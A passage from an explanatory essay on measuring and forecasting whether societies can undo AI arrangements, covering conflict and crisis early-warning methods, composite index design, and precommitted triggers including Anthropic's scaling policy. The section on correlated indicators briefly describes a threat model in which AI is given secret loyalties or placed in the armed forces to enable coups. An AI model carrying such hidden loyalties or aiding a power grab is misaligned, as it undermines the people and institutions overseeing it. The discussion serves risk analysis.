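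Much of the accuracy came from predicting that wars already under way would continue. The original version had overestimated the risk in countries with recent fighting and underestimated it in peaceful ones. Hegre and colleagues therefore added models trained only on the outbreak of violence. These did badly overall, since most conflict in the data is a continuation of earlier conflict, but they were the best at predicting the first month of a new conflict. Recent violence mattered more for forecasts one month ahead, while the political system and economic conditions mattered more for forecasts three years ahead.

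Faster data introduced new errors. For example, the estimated risk in Ghana rose because of a mistake in the provisional conflict records, which the compilers later corrected.

ViEWS now also forecasts how many people will die in a conflict, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*, but outbreaks remain hard to predict. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports that current systems are much better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting when violence will begin. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains part of the reason. A model trained to minimize its average error gains little from predicting a rare outbreak correctly and loses a lot if it is wrong, so it will usually predict that peaceful places stay peaceful. The paper suggests giving models a large extra reward for correct outbreak predictions. Designers of AI indicators face the same choice about what to reward, because a model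 that always predicts that next month will resemble this month can score very well and still miss the important changes.

### Why almost nobody foresaw 1989

Some collapses are hard to predict even with excellent data, because people hide what they want. In a survey by the Allensbach Institute a few months after East Germany's revolution of 1989, 76 per cent of East Germans said it had taken them completely by surprise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) had offered an explanation before the Berlin Wall fell. People who dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can persuade a few of them to speak out, which persuades others to do the same, until a government that had seemed unshakeable loses its support.

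Suppose ten officials dislike an order, and each will refuse it once enough colleagues have refused. The numbers of colleagues they need are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first official refuses alone and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two officials who needed two colleagues needs only one. That official joins the first, their two refusals bring in the next, and soon all ten have refused. The average number of colleagues needed has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, too small a change for a survey to detect.

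After a revolution, people no longer have a reason to hide their grievances, so the regime's collapse seems inevitable. Researchers who then look for warning signs will find many, although nobody could have seen most of them beforehand.

Hidden preferences can also make an AI arrangement look more permanent than it is. Staff might praise a system in public while privately waiting for others to object first. List experiments, which hide individual answers, can reveal some of this discontent, but they can't show exactly how many others would have to object before each person would. And if AI has already replaced eight of ten officials, the remaining two can't start a large revolt, however unhappy they are.

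### Financial crises

Financial crises are easier to study than revolutions because there are more of them and economists have detailed monthly data. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, developed what became known as the signals method. Kaminsky and Reinhart (1999) extended it to banking crises in *The Twin Crises*. An indicator gives a signal when it passes a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months. Economists choose the threshold that gives the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

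(share of quiet months with a signal) ÷ (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

The best indicator in the 1998 study was an unusually strong inflation-adjusted exchange rate. It gave a signal in 25 per cent of the months before a crisis and 5 per cent of other months, a ratio of about 0.2. A useless indicator would have a ratio of 1. On average, its first signal came 17 months before the crisis.

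A crisis followed 67 per cent of these signals, a far higher share than for any of the political models. The main reason is that about 28 per cent of all months in the sample fell within two years before a crisis. If only 2 per cent of months had, a crisis would have followed about 9 per cent of the same indicator's signals.

The signals method also did worse on new events. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) tested how well three existing models would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. Two gave no useful forecasts. The signals method's forecasts were somewhat informative but still unreliable.

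The crisis of 2008 was an even harder test. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel tried to explain why it hurt some countries more than others. They measured the damage in 107 countries by changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates in 2008. They then tested more than 60 possible causes, including house prices, banking rules and foreign debt, using data from 2006 or earlier. Most of the commonly suggested causes did not explain the differences. Rose and Spiegel were therefore sceptical of early warning systems, which have to predict when a crisis will happen as well as which countries it will hit.

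The results of studies of warning indicators depend partly on how researchers measure the damage. In *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, Frankel and Saravelos followed countries into 2009 and found that those with larger foreign currency reserves had suffered less. But they were studying a crisis whose course they already knew.

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *Predictable Financial Crises*, which covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They looked for periods when credit growth over the previous three years was in the top fifth of its historical range and asset price growth was in the top third. In those periods, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent when neither had grown that fast.

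These results are compatible with Rose and Spiegel's. A credit boom can make a crisis more likely in one country over several years, even if it does not explain which countries suffer most when a crisis spreads around the world. Fast credit growth and fast price growth together were also more informative than either alone. A similar sign for AI might be an organisation rapidly expanding its use of AI while rapidly losing the ability to work without it. But economists know the 40 per cent figure only because they have seen how dozens of credit booms ended, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

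### Slow recovery as a warning sign

*Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes an approach from ecology that needs no list of past disasters. As a system nears a certain kind of tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern known as critical slowing down. For example, a lake close to turning permanently murky takes longer than a healthy lake to clear after a storm stirs up mud.

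The simplest mathematical version is x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + shock, where x is the distance from the normal state and φ is the share of that distance that remains one period later. If the shocks are independent with variance 1, the variance V of x satisfies V = φ²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − φ²).

| Persistence φ | Variance | Periods until half a disturbance has faded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.9 |
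| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 13.5 |

As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples even though the shocks are no larger. Doubling the size of the shocks would raise the variance about as much without any loss of resilience, so researchers need to check persistence too.

The method has worked in at least one experiment. Carpenter and colleagues (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011) gradually added large predatory fish to a lake and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

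But a large enough shock can tip a system that still recovers quickly from small ones. In *Tipping Points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) found no slowing of recovery before a series of abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice, and concluded that random shocks had probably caused them. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that stock prices became more variable before major crashes but did not recover more slowly. Recovery would likewise not slow before a sudden decision to dismiss every human caseworker.

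Choosing cases after the fact can also make the method look better than it is. Dakos and colleagues (2008) found signs of slowing before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, but they chose periods that they already knew ended in a change. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that were not losing resilience. Some collapsed by chance, and these often showed the supposed warning signs beforehand, because a system that drifts towards collapse by chance looks like one that is slow to recover. A fair test has to include systems that showed the same signs and did not collapse.

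Estimating φ takes a lot of data. With 40 observations and a true value of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.27. Ten years of quarterly figures would therefore not reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7, although the table shows that recovery takes almost twice as long at 0.7.

For AI, it also matters which arrangement is slow to recover. If a hospital's manual procedures take longer to get going after each outage, its alternative to AI is getting weaker and may be about to give way. But an AI arrangement that is already locked in may recover very quickly. If the AI system returns to full use soon after every attempt to withdraw it, as GPT-4o did in August 2025, that is a bad sign for anyone who wants to undo the arrangement.

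### Forecasting something that has not happened before

Goldstone and colleagues had usable data on 117 episodes of instability, but there is no list of countries that have tried and failed to withdraw AI from essential work. Researchers would have to observe about 60 such failures to confirm that a warning system catches 80 per cent of them, with a margin of error of ten percentage points, and that is too many to wait for if the failures are irreversible.

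Researchers could instead test their indicators on smaller events that happen often. For example, a ministry could predict which of its 200 offices would be able to work for a week without AI, then compare those predictions with what happens in each outage or switch-off drill. If only half of the offices rated "safe" cope, the ministry learns that the rating is unreliable before anything permanent has happened. Good results would be less conclusive, because offices that can borrow staff from each other during a local outage could not do so if all 200 lost their AI at once.

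Rapid AI progress makes old evidence less useful. Goldstone and colleagues' two-year lead time was a strength when political institutions changed slowly. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons double more than six times in two years, growing about a hundredfold. A relationship estimated at the start of that period might no longer hold at the end, even with no delay in reporting the data. Bowlsby and colleagues found that a model of much slower changes had lost accuracy within about a decade.

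Forecasters can find out when their model is failing by publishing dated predictions, as ViEWS does, and scoring them against a simple alternative. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. But if an event happens 2 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts 2 per cent gets 0.0196, which looks excellent even though the predictions don't show when the event is more likely. A new indicator is useful only if it beats such a baseline on events after its publication.

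A warning system also has to keep publishing forecasts. CoupCast's original series ends in August 2021, during the surge in coups. The project moved to the University of Central Florida that December, and its contributors later planned a relaunch for spring 2025. The project's former host had come to doubt that the predictions could affect policy, and *Estimating State Instability* (2012) likewise found that warnings from quantitative models had not led to plans.

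People can also react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. A president warned of a coup may purge the army, which could prevent the coup or provoke it. An AI company that learns it is about to cross a regulator's threshold may reorganise its contracts. Because the predictions were sensitive, Cebotari and colleagues withheld the names of high-risk countries that had not had a coup. That reduces the risk of a harmful reaction, but also stops outsiders from counting false alarms.

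Even a helpful reaction makes a warning system harder to judge, because a true alarm looks false if the event is prevented. In the example at the start of this section, 16 of the 212 alarms were true. If governments responded to every alarm and prevented half of the coups, a coup would follow only eight alarms, and the apparent share of true alarms would fall from 7.5 to 3.8 per cent.

Where the stakes are low, a regulator could respond to a random half of the alarms and compare the results. But with 106 alarms in each group, one would expect about eight events in the group without responses and four in the group with them, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. For most serious risks, leaving half of the alarms unanswered would be unacceptable, so the regulator would have to look for evidence of what each response changed, such as whether a hospital that received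 a warning rehired staff and performed better in its next drill.

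## Can the indicators be combined into one measure?

Goldstone and colleagues could use past episodes to estimate how much each of their four predictors of instability mattered, but nobody has such a record for AI. Anyone who wants a single score for reversibility therefore has to use judgement to choose its components and their weights.

### Two attempts so far

The most developed proposal is an index of power, *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025). It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The index would describe each relationship by A's resources, the means A can use, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect, and how likely A is to succeed. The framework also includes what B would lose by refusing. This part is closest to reversibility,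 because a hospital that would lose its records by rejecting a supplier's new terms cannot realistically leave.

However, the index would cover only power that somebody exercises. A supplier that could cut off a hospital but has never threatened to would barely affect the index, although the hospital's options are just as limited.

Kim and colleagues propose a design for the index but compute no scores. They leave the choice of final indicators to a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This keeps forceful speakers from dominating. But the panel would include technology companies, which have an interest in how the index measures their power. Publishing each group's preferred weights separately would show whether the companies chose weights that made them look better.

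*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, is simpler. It is designed to show separate indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and the state, next to a feed of recent news. It has the same weakness as adoption figures, because AI's influence can grow while people remain able to withdraw it.

### From raw figures to scores

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides building an index into ten steps. The builder starts with a theory of what the index should measure, chooses data, fills gaps and examines how the data are related. The builder then puts the data on a common scale, weights and combines them, and tests how far the result depends on those choices. The last steps are to trace the result back to the data, compare it with other indicators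 and present it.

The choice of data can change the answer a lot. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of total computing power at just over 60 per cent. Squaring those shares gives a minimum HHI for chip designers of 0.69 and about 0.36 respectively. Both shares can be right, since the first measures one quarter's sales in money and the second measures accumulated computing power.

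Estimating missing scores is riskier here than in most indices, because an organisation may be hiding its worst figure. Suppose a ministry has scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale where 1 means fully open, and it stops publishing the third. If the index replaces the missing score with the average of the other two, the ministry's overall score rises from 0.63 to 0.9. It would be safer to publish the range of possible overall scores, which is 0.6 to 0.93.

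The usual way to put different quantities on one scale is

score = (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

where "worst" and "best" are often the lowest and highest values in that year's data. For reversibility that is a mistake. Suppose three countries could do 80, 50 and 20 per cent of their essential work without AI. They score 1, 0.5 and 0. If those capacities fall to 40, 25 and 10 per cent, the countries still score 1, 0.5 and 0. Every country has lost half its fallback capacity and the index has not moved.

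Fixed end points solve this problem, especially if they mark something that matters in practice. The benefits office described earlier needs 30 per cent of its normal output to handle urgent claims, so 30 per cent could score 0 and 100 per cent could score 1. The office's fallback capacity of 72 per cent after one year then scores 0.6, and its 37 per cent after three years scores 0.1. If the scale started at zero output instead, the three-year score would be 0.37, which looks much less urgent.

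### How to combine the scores

Suppose each of two countries has three routes by which people could undo an AI arrangement.

| | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route almost closed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All routes partly open | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first country does better on the average and the maximum, and worse on the other two. The average lets a high score make up for a low one at a constant rate. With the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, a low score becomes harder to make up for the lower it gets.

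If lacking any one capacity is enough to cause lock-in, the combined measure should be the lowest reversibility score among the indicators. For example, a city with the legal right to drop an AI system is still stuck if it has no staff to replace it. The measure should be the highest score if any one option is enough to reverse course. A firm that can switch to a good rival supplier, for instance, doesn't also need to be able to run its own model.

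Most real cases mix the two. Suppose a hospital wants to stop using an AI system that decides which patients to see first. It needs the authority to stop, which scores 0.8, and at least one replacement. A rival supplier scores 0.3, an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers scores 0.2, and its nurses score 0.6. The combined score is the lower of the authority score and the best replacement's score, which is 0.6. If the experienced nurses leave and the nurses' score drops to 0.2, the rival supplier becomes the best replacement and the combined score halves to 0.3. A plain average of all four scores would fall only from 0.48 to 0.38. Engineers use similar logic in fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that would cause an accident.

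The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched. All three have to happen, so blocking any one is enough, and the combined score should be the maximum of the scores for safeguards against each condition. But they list several ways power could become entrenched, such as rulers no longer needing a coalition or societies being unable to function without AI. If any one of these is enough to entrench power, the score for that condition should be the minimum of the scores for safeguards against each.

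The minimum has practical drawbacks. If ten safeguards all truly score 0.6 and each measurement has an independent error of typically 0.1, the lowest reading will average about 0.45, so the index will make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The minimum also ignores any change in the other nine scores, and someone could improve the result by falsifying only one figure.

The geometric mean is a popular compromise, but compromise formulas can contain trade-offs that nobody would defend if they saw them written down. The United Nations adopted the geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010. The economist Martin Ravallion then pointed out that the new formula gave longevity much less weight in poor countries than in rich ones. A poor country's score could rise with a little economic growth even while its life expectancy was falling.

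None of these rules accounts for routes that reinforce one another. Rose Hadshar, who studies AI-enabled power concentration, told 80,000 Hours that she worries less about any single route than about several operating together. If that is right, losing a second safeguard should lower the overall score more than losing the first. But if three scores start at 0.9 and two fall to 0.1 in turn, the average drops by 0.27 each time, and the minimum drops with the first loss but doesn't change with the second. One could instead average how far each score falls short of 1, square the result and subtract it from 1. The overall score would then go from 0.99 to 0.87 to 0.60, so the second loss would lower it about twice as much as the first. The squaring is arbitrary, though, and there are no past cases to check it against.

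### What the weights assume

Any set of weights for the indicators reflects a theory of how people lose their options. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, offers one such theory. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Heads of government play a part in most of that risk. The essay gives the highest probabilities to an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and to the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that rest on a company leader alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

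These are one author's estimates, with wide ranges. They combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

An indicator's weight should reflect how much the risk changes when the indicator changes. Such estimates measure how likely each route is, so they should not be used directly as weights. Company leaders alone account for 8 of the 23 percentage points, so weighting by likelihood would give limits on companies about a third of the weight and limits on heads of government most of the rest. But excellent courts do not make a democracy any safer from a foreign autocracy that overtakes it in AI. The relevant indicator for that route is the gap between the two countries' models and computing power.

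The estimates also leave out cases where people become dependent on AI without any small group taking over. Somebody who worries more about that would choose very different weights. In this invented example, the "takeover" weights are 60 per cent for checks on political leaders, 35 per cent for checks on companies and 5 per cent for the ability to do without AI. The "dependence" weights, in the same order, are 20, 20 and 60 per cent.

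| | Checks on leaders | Checks on companies | Ability to do without AI | Takeover score | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Country Y | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Country Y is safer under the first theory and Country X under the second. Equal weights would put X ahead, 0.67 to 0.57, but they are no more neutral than the other weights. Using them means treating losses of the same size as equally important in every column, and the weights change whenever someone splits one indicator into two.

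### Measures that pull both ways

Releasing an open-weight model gives customers a way to leave their supplier but makes the model impossible to recall. If the release raises the score for customers' ability to switch from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the score for the government's ability to withdraw the model from 0.9 to 0.3, the average stays at 0.6 despite a large change for both groups.

Somebody has to specify who wants to undo what before any weighting can settle this. The release is good news for a firm afraid of losing its supplier, but bad news for a regulator who has just learned that the model helps people make weapons, and no later decision can fix that. The release also may not spread power very widely, because a developer could make its AI widely available and still capture nearly all the economic gains, as Stead and Hobbs note.

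American dominance in computing power is similarly ambiguous. Of the routes Forethought lists, it should make an autocracy overtaking the democracies less likely, but it also increases the power an American president could gain by teaming up with a leading company. An index that scored the US share of the world's chips as either good or bad would be wrong about one of these two routes, which are the largest.

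### Measures that move together

Several indicators can worsen at once from a single cause. Davidson and colleagues argue that exclusive access to advanced AI would increase the two other risk factors for coups that they describe. A head of state could use the AI's advice to place AI loyal to one person in the armed forces, and a company's chief executive could use it to plant secret loyalties in systems that others rely on. The gap between internal and public models, the number of soldiers who could refuse an order, and the results of loyalty audits might then all get worse within a year.

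Whether to count correlated indicators separately depends on what they measure. The top five companies' share of compute and the HHI of compute owners both measure how concentrated compute ownership is, so including both would unintentionally double its weight. But soldiers who can refuse orders and software without secret loyalties are separate safeguards, so a country that loses both has lost two safeguards, even if they had a single cause of failure. Statistical methods that set weights from correlations cannot distinguish these cases, because the indicators can move together in both.

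Measures that share the same errors provide little independent evidence. Averaging n measures whose errors have a correlation of r is as good as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so ten measures with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent measures. Ten democracy scores from the same V-Dem experts could therefore agree closely and still provide much less evidence than ten independent scores would.

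### One score or a panel of gauges

Kim and colleagues make a reasonable case for combining the indicators into a single number. The Human Development Index drew policymakers' attention beyond income, which a list of twenty technical series would probably never have done. The OECD also considers composite indexes the best way to summarise the kind of qualitative information it collects, but warns that users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the numbers were produced. But Kim and colleagues themselves list reducing power to a single number among the common mistakes in measuring it.

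A panel shows each indicator separately. In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi compared a single measure of economic progress and sustainability to a car meter that added the speed to the remaining fuel. The driver needs both figures, because speeding and running low on fuel require different responses. Similarly, a government could not tell from a falling reversibility score whether to train caseworkers, renegotiate a contract or protect a court.

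Panels also work better when data arrive at different speeds. Chip sales figures come out every quarter, while V-Dem can take 14 months to report an event. A combined score published every quarter would mix new figures with much older ones, and a sudden loss of legislative oversight would not affect it until the following year.

But a panel allows selective reading, because critics of AI can cite an indicator that fell while supporters cite one that rose. Some of these changes may be errors. If each of twenty indicators has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that year. The publisher can limit selective reading by fixing the list of indicators in advance, showing the margin of error on each, and publicly explaining why before dropping one.

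For a whole country or the world, a panel of separate indicators seems much easier to justify than a combined score, because no agreed theory connects a court's independence to a hospital's staffing. A combined score makes more sense for a single arrangement whose parts people understand. For example, a hospital can work out what it would need in order to stop using its AI system next month, build a score from those requirements, and test the score by switching the system off for a day.

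## What should happen when an indicator crosses a threshold?

A hospital that does badly on a day without its AI system still has to act on the result. People often fail to act on much more serious warnings, even when they believe them. One remedy is a precommitted trigger, an indicator value chosen in advance that sets off a specified response.

### Somalia in 2011

In August 2010 the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecast poor rains in the Horn of Africa. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) says its warnings soon became dire. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes 11 months of warnings, including a specific famine warning in March 2011. The United Nations declared a famine on 20 July, and the first World Food Programme airlift reached Mogadishu a week later.

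About 258,000 people probably died in Somalia's 2011 famine, half of them under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). By common estimates, about half the victims were already dead when the UN declared a famine. One of the official criteria for famine is a death rate above two per 10,000 people a day, so donors who wait for a declaration will always act after many people have died.

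DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, gave $3 million to a UN fund for Somalia in March 2011. Its later evaluation notes that donors had compelling evidence at the start of that year, but most of the money came after the famine declaration. No funding rule could have prevented all of the delay, because some of it had other causes. In Tufts Now's *Unnatural Disaster*, the researcher Dan Maxwell explains that the armed group al-Shabaab, which controlled much of the south, expelled aid agencies or threatened them until they left.

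Fear of a false alarm may also have mattered. Simon Mason, a researcher quoted in Third World Resurgence, found that forecasters and the people who use forecasts both play safe because they are afraid of being wrong. A FEWS NET analyst denied that this had happened in the Horn of Africa.

### Why decide in advance?

Suppose a warning has a 30 per cent chance of being right. An early response would cost $50 million and prevent a crisis that would otherwise cost $1 billion. Waiting costs $300 million on average, so responding is clearly better. But an official in one of ten donor governments has different incentives. If they act alone, there is a 70 per cent chance that they will have to explain why they wasted the money. If they wait, there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis, and they will share the blame with nine others. Their expected share of the blame is 0.7 if they act and 0.03 if they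 wait.

With a precommitted trigger, the official only has to follow a rule, and critics have to blame the rule rather than the official. Setting the trigger early also means bargaining over it when less is at stake. A ministry will accept a limit on staff cuts more readily while it is far from that limit. Once it reaches the limit, the ministry and its AI supplier both have reasons to ask for another month, and each month of delay reduces the lead time.

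The drawback of a trigger is that it can't reflect what people learn after setting it. Triggers therefore work best when the response is easy to undo and the effects of delay would be hard to reverse. A hiring drive meets those conditions much better than a permanent ban.

### Banks: a firm response to a late signal

In 1991, the US Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied 72 struggling banks. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to deal with banks informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that in about half the cases, supervision had neither restored the bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, nor fixed the underlying problems. GAO thought regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and it proposed a system of tripwires.

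In 1991, the US Congress passed rules for undercapitalized banks, called prompt corrective action. By the simplest measure, a bank whose capital fell below 4 per cent of its assets had to limit its growth and submit a plan to raise more capital. At 2 per cent, regulators normally had to take over the bank within 90 days.

The tripwires did not prevent heavy losses in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Inspectors general found that the regulators had mostly done what the law required (Federal Reserve OIG (2011)).

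Capital was a poor choice of indicator because it deteriorates later than other signs of a bank's health, a GAO finding reported in American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital. If borrowers will never repay $10 million, the bank is already insolvent, but its reported capital stays at 8 per cent until it records the losses. GAO had noticed in 1991 that trouble usually started with bad assets, weak earnings or poor management, yet Congress based the main thresholds for intervention on capital. An AI threshold that was crossed only when people failed to cope with an outage would repeat this mistake, because experienced staff would have left years earlier.

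### Deficits: a clear threshold that nobody enforced

European Union members agreed to keep budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, and countries in the euro could be fined for persistent breaches. In November 2003, France and Germany were both over the limit. The European Commission recommended the next step towards sanctions, but the finance ministers put the proceedings on hold. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, and several other countries could expect to need the same leniency one day.

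In 2011, the EU reversed the default for some sanctions, so that they take effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against them. But the Commission still has to propose them, and in 2016 it recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said that year that it had been lenient towards France "because it is France".

The threshold still had some effect. In a 2018 study, the IMF economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that deficits in EU countries bunched around 3 per cent and that large deficits became rarer. But surpluses became rarer too, as though governments had treated the limit as a target.

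### Floods: money that arrives before the water

Some humanitarian funds agree on a forecast threshold, a budget and a plan before a disaster. In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding on Bangladesh's Jamuna river passed such a threshold, and a UN fund released about $5.2 million before the water peaked. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households.

Ashley Pople and colleagues compared households that received the payments with similar households that received nothing. Recipients were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a day without food during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The payments were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the households may explain part of the result. The comparison is still much better evidence that the payments helped than their speed alone.

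Automatic rules can also miss a disaster. Malawi had bought drought insurance that paid out according to a computer model of rainfall and crops. During the drought of 2015–16, about 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the model estimated that only about 20,000 were affected, partly because it assumed a slower-growing kind of maize than farmers had planted. The insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million, months late. A good trigger includes a way for people to respond when the indicator is obviously wrong.

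### AI developers' if-then commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters and to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original announcement.

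The thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more capable models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. The biggest change came in February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the old policy set out the safeguards each capability level required and included a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more flexible responses.

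Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, and its own are worse. OpenAI is at most a few months away from such a model, so the first condition probably does not hold, and Anthropic would struggle to prove the second. The company can still choose to pause when neither condition is met.

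Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but a commitment that gives way under competition is least reliable when the pressure to wait is greatest.

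Anthropic has since judged that one of the policy's thresholds has been crossed. The threshold concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in early November, the company told investors it might meet this threshold very soon, and that it had once noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a week later, the company told them it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

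Acting on a forecast is sensible, given what happened with bank capital. The policy links crossing the threshold to better security, closer monitoring of AI development inside Anthropic, and outside review of the company's risk reports, but crossing it does not alone require Anthropic to stop training.

Anthropic also does most of the judging. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. An outside firm checks only procedural compliance, about once a year. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, as METR has done, but they can't order a delay.

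### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may wait longer if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

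Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model shows that a developer can slow down without waiting for a disaster. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose, so investors did not seem to mind. But a voluntary delay is not a trigger, because outsiders can't predict the next one and have no published test for whether Anthropic should be satisfied in January.

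The delay may also achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks. The estimate covers only the effect on capabilities, not what 100 more people working on safety might accomplish.

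In Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. If Anthropic kept this up, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their estimate is not independent of Lifland's.

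Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. It would indeed slow AI down only a little, but it is better designed than the training delay because its trigger, its length and what Anthropic must do are all set in advance. Amodei wants legislation to make such waits compulsory. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of measuring risk is so immature.

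### An example trigger

Some measures of reversibility are easier to judge than an AI model's ability to make weapons. The benefits office described earlier needs 30 per cent of its normal output to handle urgent claims by hand, and it must start recruiting before its fallback capacity drops below 42 per cent. The following rule is for that office.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of normal output that staff achieve without AI, in a five-day drill every quarter |
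| Threshold | Below 50% in two drills in a row, or below 40% in one |
| Data source | The national audit office, which picks the dates, staff and claims and publishes the results within two weeks |
| Decision-maker | The auditor certifies the figure, and nobody else has to approve the response |
| Response | The office stops cutting caseworkers and handing new kinds of claims to AI, and starts recruiting with money already set aside |
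| End of response | Two drills in a row above 60% |
| Expiry | After three years, on the same day as the legal authority to use the AI system |

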